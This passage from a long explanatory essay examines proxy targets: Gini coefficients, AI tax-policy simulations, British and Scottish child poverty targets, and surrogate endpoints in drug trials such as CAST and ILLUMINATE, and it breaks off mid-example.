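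Whether inequality is rising therefore depends on the comparison. It rose by 0.005 from the previous September but fell by 0.007 from the previous March. Both changes are within the 0.01 that researchers often ignore. Over the two years from March 2024 it fell by 0.011, which is modest evidence of a real reduction in spending inequality.

The long-term plan, summarised in the Kementerian Koordinator Bidang Perekonomian's *Ringkasan Rencana Pembangunan Jangka Menengah Nasional Tahun 2025–2029* (2025), sets a harder goal. Between March 2020 and March 2026 the Gini coefficient fell by about 0.002 a year. At that rate it would be about 0.327 in 2045, slightly above the goal.

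Meeting a target for the Gini coefficient would still leave a lot unknown about poverty, wealth and opportunity. The number of poor Indonesians fell while inequality rose in the latest figures, according to Republika's *BPS Catat Jumlah Penduduk Miskin Menurun, tapi Tingkat Ketimpangan Naik* (2026), so the coefficient can be a poor guide to poverty. A coefficient based on spending also leaves out wealth. CELIOS's *Ketimpangan Ekonomi Indonesia 2026* (2026) estimates that the 50 richest Indonesians own as much as 55 million others. If those 50 people doubled their fortunes and saved all the gains, the coefficient would not change. Riefky (2026), in *Beyond the Gini ratio*, argues that Indonesia's fairly stable coefficient hides a "missing middle" and institutions that may be narrowing people's opportunities.

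South Africa chose a much bigger reduction. Its 2012 National Development Plan aims to lower the coefficient from 0.69 to 0.60 by 2030. The World Bank's figure of 0.63 can't show whether the plan is working, because it comes from a 2014 survey and measures inequality in consumption, while the plan's target is for income.

### Two numbers instead of one

Very different societies can have the same Gini coefficient, even when income is measured perfectly. To study an alternative, Kristin Blesch, Oliver Hauser and Jon Jachimowicz compared 17 mathematical models of income distribution in *Measuring inequality beyond the Gini coefficient may clarify conflicting findings* (2022), using data from 3,056 American counties. Models with more than one parameter consistently fitted the data better than those with only one, and the two-parameter Ortega model fitted best.

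The model gives L(p), the share of all income that goes to the poorest fraction p of the population. It can be written as

L(p) = p^α × [1 − (1 − p)^(1−γ)].

If α and γ are both 0, L(p) = p and everyone has the same income. Raising α mainly takes income from the bottom, while raising γ mainly concentrates it at the top. The Gini coefficient is 0.40 both when α is 4/3 and γ is 0, and when α is 0 and γ is 4/7.

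| Share of all income | α = 4/3, γ = 0 | α = 0, γ = 4/7 |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest 10% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Poorest 40% | 11.8% | 19.7% |
| Richest 10% | 21.8% | 37.3% |
| Richest 1% | 2.3% | 13.9% |

In the first society the poorest tenth have almost nothing, but no one is very rich. In the second the poor are much better off relative to the average, while the richest 1% have about 14 times the average income. A government would much prefer the second if it were worried about destitution, but the first if it were worried about rich donors.

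Blesch and colleagues then looked at 100 outcomes in areas such as health, crime and social mobility. The two numbers often correlated with these outcomes differently from the Gini coefficient, sometimes in the opposite direction, which might explain some of the conflicting research on the effects of inequality. But the correlations don't establish what a policy would do, and the two numbers, like any index of incomes, don't show why incomes differ.

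### The AI Economist

Real governments set Gini targets but, unlike simulated ones, rarely pursue them single-mindedly. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) built a small artificial economy in which one AI system sets taxes and others work and pay them. All of them learn by reinforcement learning, trying different actions and gradually favouring those that earn more reward.

The workers live on a grid, where they gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Each house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. The less skilled learn to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled learn to buy them and build. A run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year the government sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end it divides the revenue equally among the workers.

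Zheng and colleagues rewarded the government for raising

(1 − normalised Gini) × total income.

The normalised Gini is the ordinary coefficient multiplied by n/(n − 1), so that it equals 1 when one of the n people has all the income. For the five people with incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, it is 0.50. Their total income is 200, so the score is 100.

This is a much better objective than the Gini coefficient alone. The score is a weighted sum of incomes, with weights that fall in equal steps from 2 for the poorest person to 0 for the richest. In the example it is 2 × 10 + 1.5 × 20 + 1 × 30 + 0.5 × 40 + 0 × 100 = 100. Destroying 60 of the top income lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.40 to 0.23 but leaves the score at 100. Taxing the richest person and sharing the money to reach the same 0.23 raises the score to 143. The government therefore has no reason to level down, though its score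 also wouldn't fall if some of the richest person's income disappeared.

The score still doesn't show whether a change came from a tax or from the end of an overcharge. It also leaves out effort. If everyone worked through the night to earn 10% more, the score would rise by 10%, even if they were miserable.

### Training workers and government together

The training has two levels because the workers' best behaviour and the best taxes depend on each other. If the workers and the tax-setter start learning at the same time, the workers may face high taxes before they know how to earn anything, and learn to do nothing.

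Zheng and colleagues therefore first trained the workers without taxes, introducing the cost of effort gradually. They then added taxes, initially capped at 10%, and made the government choose rates largely at random so that the workers would learn to respond to many tax systems. The government then started to favour the rates that scored best, while the workers kept adapting. This stage took a billion steps.

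The researchers compared the result with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates tax rates from the distribution of income and how strongly people's incomes respond to tax. In a simple economy where everyone makes one decision, the AI government learned nearly the same taxes as the formula. In the larger economy, it beat the formula's score by more than 12% with four workers and by 8.6% with ten.

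The formula does worse there because it assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. When the government raised the tax rate on high incomes, the best builder bought less wood and stone, so the gatherers earned less even though their own tax rate hadn't changed. Linked causes like this can make a policy fail, and the AI government could learn about this one by trial and error.

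Part of the gain may arise because the formula is designed to maximise a weighted average of people's well-being, not equality times income. Zheng and colleagues chose the version of the formula that scored best, but a stylised version of the American federal tax often scored higher. They also trained the AI government on a measure of well-being that does count effort, and its gain over the formula was then just over 8% with four workers and just over 2% with ten.

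### How simulated workers reduced their tax

In the simulation with four workers, the AI government charged the highest tax rates on middle incomes, from 39 to 160 coins, and low rates on the brackets just above and below. High earners learned to exploit this by earning a lot in some years and little in others.

Suppose the rate is 10% on the first 40 coins, 60% on the next 120 and 10% on anything more. Someone who earns 160 in each of two years pays 76 a year, or 152 in total. Someone who earns 320 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 92. Zheng and colleagues didn't see income being shifted between years in this way under the American schedule, because its rates rise with income, so an uneven income only increases the tax.

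The AI government still scored higher than the alternatives, since it had learned to set taxes while the workers were learning to avoid them. Goodhart's money equation failed partly because it was based on a period before banks had adapted to the new rules, and training both sides together avoids that mistake. But the simulated workers could only change the timing of their income, not hide it, so the score remained accurate. A real government that rewarded officials for a lower coefficient would also have to worry about false figures.

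### Minimising inequality in TaxAI

In *TaxAI* (2023), Mi, Zhang and colleagues built a larger simulation, with up to 10,000 households that decide how much to work and save. The government taxes income and wealth and chooses how much to spend. Mi and colleagues used American survey data to set the households' starting wealth, and gave the government four alternative objectives, one of which was to minimise the product of the Gini coefficients for income and wealth.

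Like the Gini coefficient, this objective ignores total income. Multiplying the income and wealth coefficients also favours extreme combinations. For example, coefficients of 0.1 for income and 0.8 for wealth give a product of 0.08, which ranks as better than the 0.09 produced by 0.3 for both.

Mi and colleagues tried nine methods on this task: a free market, a traditional search method and seven kinds of reinforcement learning. They report that BMFAC did best and reached the lowest wealth Gini coefficient. In BMFAC, the government sets a policy, the households adapt to it, and the government then revises it. They show the results only as training curves, with no table of final scores. The experiment therefore shows that an AI system can lower the two coefficients in a simulation, but gives little idea of the trade-offs.

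In another, more informative task, the government tried to maximise welfare, which rises with households' consumption and falls with their hours of work. Mi and colleagues recorded the Gini coefficients but did not include them in the reward. The table gives results for 100 households.

| Method | Welfare | Wealth Gini | Income Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free market | 3 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| IPPO | 1,035 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
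| MADDPG | 1,345 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| HATRPO | 1,945 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| HAPPO | 1,986 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| HAA2C | 2,113 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| MAPPO | 3,335 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| BMFAC | 3,722 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

A lower wealth Gini coefficient did not always go with higher welfare. BMFAC had the lowest coefficient and the highest welfare, but MAPPO came second in welfare with a coefficient of 0.61, while HAPPO had a coefficient of 0.52 and much lower welfare. MADDPG had the same coefficient as MAPPO but only 40% of its welfare.

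Income inequality was an even worse guide to welfare than wealth inequality. The free market had the lowest income Gini coefficient, but its economy collapsed after one year. Among the seven learning methods, the correlation with welfare was about −0.45 for the wealth coefficient and +0.38 for the income coefficient, so more unequal incomes went with slightly higher welfare. Seven results are too few to establish a general relationship. The economies also lasted anywhere from 163 to 300 years, which may explain some of the differences in welfare.

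The households in TaxAI also learned to pay less tax. In one test, Mi and colleagues compared households trained by MADDPG with others that acted randomly or followed a standard economic rule. The trained households worked and consumed less, paid the least tax and had the highest well-being. Mi and colleagues call this tax evasion, although the households hid nothing and only did less of what the government taxed.

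### Asking people to vote

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained an AI system to divide money in ways that people would vote for. They were trying to avoid choosing an index.

Groups of four people played an investment game for real money. They started with unequal amounts, and each decided how much to put into a common fund. The fund grew, and a set of rules determined each player's share. Players tried two sets of rules, one designed by the AI system and one by humans, and voted for the set they preferred. To train the system, Koster and colleagues first built simulated players that imitated how real people had played and voted.

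The AI system's rules won a majority against the human alternatives, which included equal shares for everyone and shares in proportion to each person's contribution. Its rules partly made up for the unequal start, but gave little to people who kept most of their money. A player who contributed both of their 2 starting coins could do well, but one who contributed 2 out of 10 could not.

A Gini coefficient can't capture this preference, because it depends only on how much people end up with. Two players may finish with the same amount even though one contributed everything and the other almost nothing, and the voters evidently cared about how much each had contributed.

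Votes are also a proxy, since a majority may vote for rules that exploit a minority, a danger Koster and colleagues acknowledge. People may also misjudge the long-term effects of rules they have tried for only a few rounds. The method is most persuasive in a small game where everyone can see how the rules work.

In *LLM Economist*, a more recent simulation by Seth Karten and colleagues (2025), language models act as both workers and government. The workers' incomes and backgrounds are based on American census data, and each worker has its own description of what it values. With up to 100 workers, the government found taxes that gave higher total welfare than those from Saez's formula, and regular votes among the workers increased the gains. The workers are more varied than those in the AI Economist, but a language model's account of how a plumber would respond to a tax may not match what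 plumbers do.

### What the simulations leave out

Zheng and colleagues say that their taxes aren't ready for use in a real country. Their simulations have only four or ten workers on a grid, too few to represent an economy, and include no employers, banks or children. TaxAI includes more of these, but it still uses a single firm to represent all employers.

More basically, the simulations include few of the causes of inequality that people disagree about. In the AI Economist, workers' incomes differ mainly because of their skill and where they start on the map. In TaxAI, the firm always pays workers exactly what an extra hour of their work adds to output, so it can't underpay them. No rich household in either simulation can lobby the government, break up a union or buy a better school for its children. Neither simulation includes a monopoly that could survive while the Gini coefficient fell.

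The simulations are good at testing whether people will avoid a tax. To test whether a government should target the Gini coefficient or the causes of inequality, researchers would have to add an employer who can underpay workers and rich households who can spend money to stop reforms. They could then reward one simulated government for lowering the Gini coefficient and another for reducing underpayment, and compare how workers fare under each.

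## Britain's child poverty targets

British governments have tried targeting both an index of child poverty and its supposed causes. From 1999 the Labour government aimed to cut the number of children in low-income households, largely by giving their parents money. In 2016 a Conservative government dropped that aim and began to report on parents without work and on exam results, which it regarded as closer to the causes of poverty.

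### From the 1999 pledge to the 2010 Act

Child poverty tripled between 1979 and 1997, according to *Lessons from recent UK experience on tackling child poverty* (Bennett, 2017). In 1999 the prime minister, Tony Blair, promised to end it by 2020. His chancellor, Gordon Brown, added two milestones, a cut of a quarter by 2004-05 and of half by 2010-11.

Labour introduced a minimum wage, expanded early education and helped lone parents look for work. But it relied most on tax credits. These are payments to families on low and middle incomes, and they shrink as a family earns more. In *Labour's record on cash transfers, poverty, inequality and the lifecycle 1997-2010*, Hills (2013) calculates that yearly spending on benefits and tax credits for children rose from £16 billion in 1996-97 to nearly £40 billion in 2009-10, after adjusting for inflation.

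Weeks before it lost the 2010 election, Labour put its targets into law with support from all parties. Under the *Child Poverty Act 2010*, no more than 1.7 million children were to be in relative low income in 2010-11. The Act also set four targets for 2020-21:

- **Relative low income:** less than 10% of children in households with an income below 60% of that year's median.
- **Low income and material deprivation:** less than 5% in households that have an income below 70% of the median and also can't afford ordinary goods and activities.
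- **Absolute low income:** less than 5% below 60% of the 2010-11 median, adjusted only for prices.
- **Persistent poverty:** less than a set percentage in relative low income for at least three years out of four. Parliament left the percentage blank, and ministers proposed 7% in 2014.

Labour missed the first target by 600,000 children, with 2.3 million still below the poverty line in 2010-11. But it had cut the rate by about a third, from 26.7% in 1996-97 to 17.5%.

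### A line at 60% of the median

Half of households have more than the median income and half have less. Before finding the median, statisticians adjust incomes for household size, because five people need more money than one. For the Act's targets, they also subtract taxes but not housing costs. In 2010-11 the median was about £418 a week, so the poverty line, 60% of the median, was £251.

A count of the children below a poverty line doesn't measure how far below it they are. If the line were £251 a week, a government with £100 a week to spend could lift 100 families on £250 out of poverty by giving them £1 each. If it gave the whole £100 to one family on £150, that family would still be £1 short and the poverty rate wouldn't change.

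The poverty line also moves with median income. Thomas Wardle, a researcher at the Centre for Social Justice think tank, pointed out in 2012 that the line had fallen from £259 a week in 2009-10 to £251 in 2010-11 because the recession had lowered the median. A child whose family had £255 a week in both years, after inflation, would have counted as poor in the first year but not in the second. Researchers at the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) agreed that relative child poverty had fallen that year without poor families becoming better off in absolute terms.

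When the economy grows, the moving line has the opposite effect. The median rose over Labour's period as a whole, which raised the poverty line. Against a line fixed at its 1996-97 level and adjusted only for prices, child poverty fell by nearly two-thirds, from 26.7% to 9.4%. The rising line therefore made most of Labour's earlier years look worse than they were, although the falling line made its last year look better. IFS thinks it sensible to watch both measures, because absolute incomes matter most from one year to the next, while over decades people's idea of an acceptable minimum rises with general living standards.

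### "Poverty plus a pound"

Iain Duncan Smith, the Conservative founder of the Centre for Social Justice who ran the welfare department from 2010 to 2016, accused Labour of settling for "poverty plus a pound". The Centre for Social Justice's *Reforming the Child Poverty Act* explains the accusation. Ministers have a reason to push families just over the poverty line, because those families then no longer count as poor. The think tank added that the government had spent £170 billion on tax credits between 2003-04 and 2009-10, and that child poverty had fallen by only four percentage points.

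It also argued that low income was mostly a symptom, and that the main causes of poverty were worklessness, family breakdown, failure at school, addiction and serious debt. A target for incomes, it said, gave ministers little reason to deal with any of them. Wardle noted that 1.3 million children had a parent addicted to alcohol or drugs, and that the official measure did not count those whose families were above the poverty line. Oakley and Tinsley (2013), in *Outcomes, Not Just Incomes*, a report for Policy Exchange, found that 17.5% of children were materially deprived but not in relative poverty, about as many as the official measure counted as poor.

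The comparison between £170 billion and four percentage points understates the effect of the tax credits. It starts in 2003, so it leaves out the first tax credits, introduced in 1999, and most of the early fall in poverty. It also assumes that poverty would have stayed the same without them. Hills cites modelling in which child poverty would have risen by 3 points between 1996-97 and 2008-09 if Labour had kept the system it inherited and raised benefits only in line with earnings. Child poverty actually fell by 5 points. The reforms therefore lowered it by 8 points relative to the inherited system, 3 of them by preventing a rise.

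### Were families clustered just above the line?

If Labour had mainly raised families' incomes to just above the poverty line, the share of children just above it should have grown by almost as much as the share below it shrank. Hills checked this by sorting children into bands of household income.

| Household income, as a share of the median | Change in the share of all children, 1996-97 to 2010-11 |
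|---|---|
| Below 40% | −0.3 points |
| 40–50% | −4.1 points |
| 50–60% | −4.6 points |
| 60–70% | +2.4 points |
| 70–80% | +2.2 points |
| 80% or more | +4.4 points |

The share of children below the poverty line fell by 9 percentage points. Only 2.4 points of that fall were matched by a rise in the band just above the line, and nearly half was matched by a rise at 80% of the median or higher. The share of children between 40% and 50% of the median, at least £42 a week below the line in 2010-11 terms, fell almost as much as the share just below the line.

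These figures are net changes and don't follow individual children. Some families could have moved from just below the line to just above it while others, already above it, moved up for unrelated reasons. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that Labour did little more than move families just across the line.

However, the share of children who were very poor, with household incomes below 40% of the median, hardly changed. Hills warns that the lowest reported incomes are unreliable because people often misreport them.

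Evidence on the depth of poverty is mixed. Across the whole population, the median poor person's income was 19% below the poverty line in 2001 and 21.4% below it in 2010. But the median shortfall can grow even when every poor person gains, because those nearest the line leave poverty and are no longer counted. Suppose three families are £5, £20 and £60 below the line, so the median shortfall is £20. If each gets £10 more, the first leaves poverty, the other two are £10 and £50 short, and the median rises to £30.

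Benefit rates are a better guide than the headline figure to what happened to poor children. In 1997-98 an out-of-work couple with two children received benefits worth 67% of the poverty line, measured after housing costs. By 2010-11 this had risen to 78%. For a couple with three children it rose from 71% to 85%, and for a lone parent with one child from 81% to 84%. These families gained, but benefits alone still left them below the line, so their gains did not lower the headline poverty figure.

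Adults without children did much worse. Benefits for a single person aged 25 or over fell from 65% of the poverty line to 52%, and relative poverty among working-age adults without children rose from 12.0% to 14.6%. Labour had no poverty target for this group. The child poverty target may not have caused the neglect, since Labour had inherited the rule that raised most benefits only in line with prices, but the target did not discourage it.

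It is harder to check whether children were stuck in poverty for years. A poverty rate of 20% every year could mean that the same fifth of children are always poor, or that every child is poor for one year in five. The annual income survey can't show which is true because it doesn't follow the same families.

### Why the deadlines favoured cash

According to IFS research cited by Oakley and Tinsley, 87% of the fall in child poverty was unrelated to changes in employment. The largest single contribution, 3.5 percentage points, came from lower poverty among lone parents who were still out of work.

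IFS attributes the reliance on benefits to the short deadlines. Higher benefits raise incomes quickly and predictably, while better schooling might take a generation to do so. By 2010-11 the government was spending about £18 billion a year more on benefits and tax credits for families with children than it would have with only the usual yearly increases. As in the two-cause model, the government was judged by a single number and spent its money on the cheapest way to change it.

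In a particularly clear case, the coalition government of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats that replaced Labour in 2010 cut other spending but committed some £8 billion to Child Tax Credit, so that its plans would have "no measurable impact on child poverty for two years". Oakley and Tinsley ask whether education, health or employment schemes would have used the money better. The government later reversed the increase.

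Tax credits could have increased worklessness by giving parents less reason to work. Hills finds that on average the reforms slightly strengthened the incentive to have a job at all, especially for lone parents, though they weakened it for second earners in couples. They also weakened the incentive to earn more. In 1996-97 a tenth of workers lost at least 55p of each extra pound to taxes and reduced benefits, and by 2009-10 a tenth lost at least 75p. Dickens and McKnight nevertheless find no sign that people's wages within a job grew more slowly, and some evidence that they stayed in work longer.

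So the critics were right that Labour's success came mainly from redistribution and wrong that it helped only the families nearest the line.

### Does money itself help children?

If low income harms children directly, the money would be worth spending even if it left every other cause of poverty untouched. Poor children do worse at school and have worse health, but that doesn't prove low income is the reason. Their parents may also have had less schooling or be ill more often, and extra cash wouldn't change that.

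Kerris Cooper and Kitty Stewart, researchers at the London School of Economics, reviewed the studies best able to separate the effect of money from these other differences. Some were randomised trials, in which researchers gave some families extra money and compared their children with those in the other families. Others used sudden changes in benefits that were unrelated to parents' behaviour. A third group followed the same children for years to see whether they did better when their parents' income rose.

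The anti-poverty charity JRF, in *Adequate incomes are key to reducing child poverty in Scotland*, quotes their 2020 conclusion that "money itself makes a difference to children's outcomes". In 2014, Ruth Lupton, a professor at Manchester, summarised their earlier review's estimate of the effect. If families whose children qualify for free school meals had an average income, the attainment gap between those children and their classmates would halve.

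That is a large effect, but moving a family from the poverty line to the median in 2010-11 would have cost about £167 a week. An extra £50 may do a child a lot of good even if the family stays in poverty, whereas an extra pound will do almost none even if it carries the family over the line. The evidence therefore supports raising poor families' incomes, but it doesn't support the choice of this particular line. It also suggests that half of the attainment gap has other causes.

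Bennett adds that parents who received more money under Labour spent it on better food and other things for their children. Even the free-market IEA accepts, in *Seven thoughts on the child poverty target*, that children do better the more money their families have, whatever their other circumstances. But it objects to the target, which it calls a measure of inequality in the lower half of the income distribution.

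### Repeal and the replacement measures

By 2015 almost nobody expected the government to meet the 2020 targets. The Centre for Social Justice cited a 2009 IFS estimate that cutting child poverty to 10% through taxes and benefits alone would cost another £19 billion. It also warned that campaigners might ask the courts to enforce the law. In July 2015 the newly elected Conservative government announced it would abandon the targets. Stewart, Burchardt and colleagues objected that the government was dropping income from the official measures entirely, in *New child poverty measures could allow government to shirk its responsibilities* (2015).

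The change took effect in 2016. *Child Poverty Measurement in the UK* (Stewart and Roberts, 2018) describes the replacements as indicators of household worklessness and of children's attainment at 16, when pupils in England take their GCSE exams. The law required ministers to report on both but set no targets. The House of Lords made the government keep publishing the income statistics, so we can compare the new measures with the old one.

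Worklessness was a poor proxy for child poverty and was becoming a worse one. *Redefining poverty will not help poor children* reports that 60% of poor children already lived with at least one working adult. The UK Government's *Our Children, Our Future* (2025) puts the share of poor children in working families at almost three-quarters, up from half in 2000. The number of children in workless households fell by 450,000 between 2010 and about 2016, which would be a success by the new measure. But the number of children in poverty after housing costs rose by 900,000 between 2010-11 and 2023-24, to 4.5 million.

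The problem with exam results is that they arrive too late. From April 2017 the government stopped paying the child element of means-tested benefits for a third or later child. This two-child limit cost affected families roughly £3,000 a year for each such child. The first of these children won't take their GCSEs until about 2033, seven years after a later government removed the limit. Exam results also depend on schools and many other things, so the effect of even a large change in family incomes might be hard to detect.

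The Centre for Social Justice had proposed a broader set of measures than the government adopted. One would have counted children in homes where no adult earned a living wage, including some of the working poor. Others dealt with addiction, debt and family breakdown. Lupton objects to combining such things in one index because nobody knows how to weight an overcrowded home against a bad diet, and because some of them cause poverty while others result from it. She would rather report them separately. In *How do experts think child poverty should be measured*, Stewart and Roberts (2016) looked at the coalition's 2012-13 consultation on new measures and found near universal support among specialists for keeping income at the centre.

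The rise in child poverty after 2010 doesn't prove that the targets had been holding it down. The IFS estimates that tax and benefit changes since 2010 cost households with children £2,200 a year on average, and £5,500 where nobody worked. The legal targets didn't prevent some of those cuts, which came while the Act was still in force. Repeal made it easier to cut benefits without breaking a promise, but a government determined to save money might have cut them anyway.

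### The two-child limit and the benefit cap

In December 2025 a Labour government published a new child poverty strategy. The government expected the main measure, abolishing the two-child limit, to lift 450,000 children out of relative poverty by 2029-30. It expected the whole strategy, including wider access to free school meals, to lift 550,000 children out of poverty.

In November 2026 the Child Poverty Action Group said that abolition had taken 300,000 children out of poverty (Mahmood, 2026, *New stats show 300,000 children have been lifted from poverty*). The government had projected the same number for 2026-27. The latest official survey covers only 2024-25, so the group's figure is probably a modelled estimate rather than a count.

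The choice of policy shows how a poverty line can still affect decisions. The government abolished the two-child limit but kept a separate benefit cap, which restricts the total that most workless households can receive. Families whose benefits are already capped gain nothing from the change. In 2024 IFS calculated that removing the cap alone would lift only 10,000 children over the line, though it would help some of the very poorest. The few families affected would gain a third of their income on average. A minister who wanted the largest fall in the poverty rate per pound would choose as the government did, while one who cared most about the deepest hardship might start with the cap. But the strategy also reports a second number, the two million children in "deep material poverty".

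Changes in how the statistics are compiled could hide the strategy's results. Francis-Devine (2026), in *Poverty in the UK*, reports a July 2026 projection of 3.6 million poor children in 2029-30, 400,000 fewer than in the baseline year. That implies a baseline of 4.0 million, but the strategy had given 4.5 million for 2023-24. Most of the difference probably arises because statisticians now take benefit payments from government records instead of relying on what people remember, and have revised the figures back to 2021-22. Half a million children may therefore have stopped being counted as poor without any change in their living conditions, as happened to some children in 2010-11.

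### Scotland's targets

Scotland kept income targets. In 2017 its parliament voted unanimously for four legal targets like those in the 2010 Act, but with incomes measured after housing costs. JRF reports the results so far.

| Share of children | 2014–17 | 2022–25 | Target for 2023-24 | Target for 2030-31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative poverty | 23% | 21% | 18% | under 10% |
| Absolute poverty | 21% | 20% (2021–24) | 14% | under 5% |
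| Low income and material deprivation | 12% | 11% | 8% | under 5% |
| Persistent poverty | 15% | 17% | 8% | under 5% |

Scotland missed all four interim targets. Relative poverty fell slightly while persistent poverty rose, so the headline rate did not show that more children were staying poor for years. However, the two figures come from different surveys, and a two-point gap could be partly noise.

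The government's main new policy is the Scottish Child Payment, a regular payment to low-income families with children. Future Economy Scotland's *Response to Programme for Government poverty policies* (2026) cites an estimate that the payment and related policies are keeping 100,000 children out of poverty this year. JRF treats one percentage point as about 10,000 children, so the policies should lower the rate by roughly 10 points, but the measured rate has fallen by only 2.

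Poverty might have risen sharply without the payment, as it would have under Labour without tax credits. The survey may also be missing some of the effect. Its Scottish sample shrank by 37% between 2017–20 and 2021–24, and statisticians still estimate who receives the Scottish payment, whereas they use actual records for British benefits. Comparing Scotland with England and Wales might help measure the effect, but the UK government said in September 2026 that it had made no such comparison (UK Parliament, *Poverty*, 2026). In November auditors told the Scottish Government to fill the gaps in its data on the payment.

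The Scottish Government now projects relative poverty of 18% in 2030-31, well above the target, and in summer 2026 it announced a review of the targets. It argues that they encourage spending on benefits and other short-term measures, much as IFS said of Labour's targets. JRF replies that ministers raised benefits because they thought benefits were too low. JRF adds that ministers decided to spend more on helping parents into work, then cut that budget and later reinstated it, which a government fixated on its targets would not have done. It suspects that the government wants easier targets because it is about to miss the current ones.

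The targets have gaps, and childcare is one of the largest. A couple who both work full time on the minimum wage may spend half their income on care for a two-year-old. Free childcare would leave them much better off, but the official measure doesn't subtract childcare costs, so their recorded income would stay the same. JRF's earlier modelling found that expanding free childcare would cut relative poverty by only 1.2 points, and only because some parents would work more. The Social Metrics Commission has designed a measure that subtracts childcare, debt repayments and the extra costs of disability. JRF would welcome a similar measure in the long run, but warns that some of the data are patchy and that waiting for better data shouldn't become an excuse for delay.

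## Cholesterol, blood pressure and other stand-ins in medical trials

Economists can only estimate how many British children would have been poor without tax credits, because the government never withheld the credits from a random half of families. Medical researchers can randomly assign patients to receive a drug or go without it, then measure in the same patients both a proxy, such as cholesterol, and what the patients want, such as staying alive. They have done this for many drugs that work in different ways, which is why medicine has the best-tested rules for deciding when to trust a proxy.

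Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, define a *clinical endpoint* as one that reflects how a patient feels, functions or survives. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement that stands in for a clinical endpoint because researchers expect it to predict benefit or harm.

Surrogates save time and money. LDL cholesterol is the cholesterol in low-density lipoprotein, particles that can lodge in artery walls. The drug company Merck needed only 303 patients and 24 weeks to show that the pill enlicitide lowers it in people with an inherited form of high cholesterol (Steinzor, 2026, *Enlicitide LDL-C Lowering Holds Across Risk Levels Up to 2 Years*). NewAmsterdam Pharma began a trial in March 2022 to find out whether another pill, obicetrapib, prevents heart attacks and strokes. It enrolled more than 9,500 patients and is still waiting for the answer.

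### Drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system and leaves the survivor with extra heartbeats. Survivors with these beats are more likely to die suddenly. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that many doctors in the 1980s expected drugs that suppress the extra beats to save lives, because the beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. The philosopher Bennett Holman thinks drug companies' money was also a major reason for the doctors' confidence.

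The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the reasoning on heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour. Its researchers first gave each patient one of three drugs and used a portable monitor to check whether it suppressed the extra beats. It did in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The researchers included only these patients in the main comparison, randomly giving each either the drug or a placebo.

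They soon stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Clinician's *Final report CAST study* (1991). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

The drugs had suppressed the extra beats in everyone who took part, so a weak effect on the surrogate can't explain this result. They were supposed to prevent deaths from arrhythmia, or disturbed heart rhythm, but it killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 patients on the drugs and 5 on placebo. The researchers didn't know why, though many cardiologists now think the drugs slow electrical signals in scarred heart muscle in a way that can set off a fatal rhythm.

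The CAST result also shouldn't be applied too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts that the trial justified a warning for patients with a previous heart attack and a weakened heart, but criticizes doctors for extending that warning to other heart diseases without direct evidence.

### Torcetrapib and HDL cholesterol

People with more high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol, the "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks. Torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between different kinds of particle in the blood. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports the ILLUMINATE trial, which tested the drug on 15,067 patients. All of them took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and a random half also took torcetrapib. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew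 who was taking torcetrapib.

After a year, HDL had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group, according to NEJM Clinician, and LDL had fallen by 25%. Although both changes looked beneficial, 93 patients taking torcetrapib died, against 59 in the comparison group, and major cardiovascular events such as heart attacks and strokes were 25% more common. The researchers ended the trial early.

Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) by about 5 mmHg, a possible explanation for the deaths. Patients whose blood pressure rose most had a lower death rate than those whose pressure rose less, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), but that comparison isn't randomised, so it doesn't rule blood pressure out. The investigators also suspected a rise in aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain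 salt, or a harmful effect of blocking CETP itself.

A side effect peculiar to torcetrapib could have hidden a real benefit from raising HDL. Genetic studies can test for that benefit because people inherit gene variants more or less at random, much as trial participants are assigned to treatments. Voight and colleagues (2012), in *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, studied a variant that raises HDL by about 5 mg/dL and hardly affects other blood fats. If HDL protected people as much as its correlation with heart attacks suggests, carriers should have had 13% fewer heart attacks. But in data on about 21,000 people with a history of heart attack and 95,000 without, carriers had about the same risk as non-carriers. Variants that raise LDL did increase the risk.

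Drug trials support the genetic evidence. In 2014 Keene and colleagues combined trials of three kinds of drug that raise HDL (niacin, fibrates and CETP inhibitors) and found no reduction in deaths. High HDL therefore seems to be mostly a sign of low risk, perhaps because slim, active people tend to have more of it. Raising it with a drug is the same kind of causal failure as forcing bored students to attend class.

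### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test for surrogates. His main criterion is that once we know a patient's surrogate reading, learning which treatment the patient received doesn't change our estimate of their risk. In symbols,

λ_T(t | S(t), Z) = λ_T(t | S(t)).

Here λ_T is the rate at which the clinical event T happens at time t among patients who have not yet had it, S(t) is the surrogate's history up to then, and Z is the treatment. The surrogate must also predict the event, so λ_T(t | S(t)) must differ from λ_T(t), and any effect of the treatment on the surrogate must change the average risk of the event. If these conditions hold, a test for an effect on the surrogate is also a test for an effect on the event.

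Suppose 1,000 patients take a placebo and 1,000 take a drug, and each patient then has either a good or a bad reading. The table compares the placebo with two imaginary drugs that improve readings equally.

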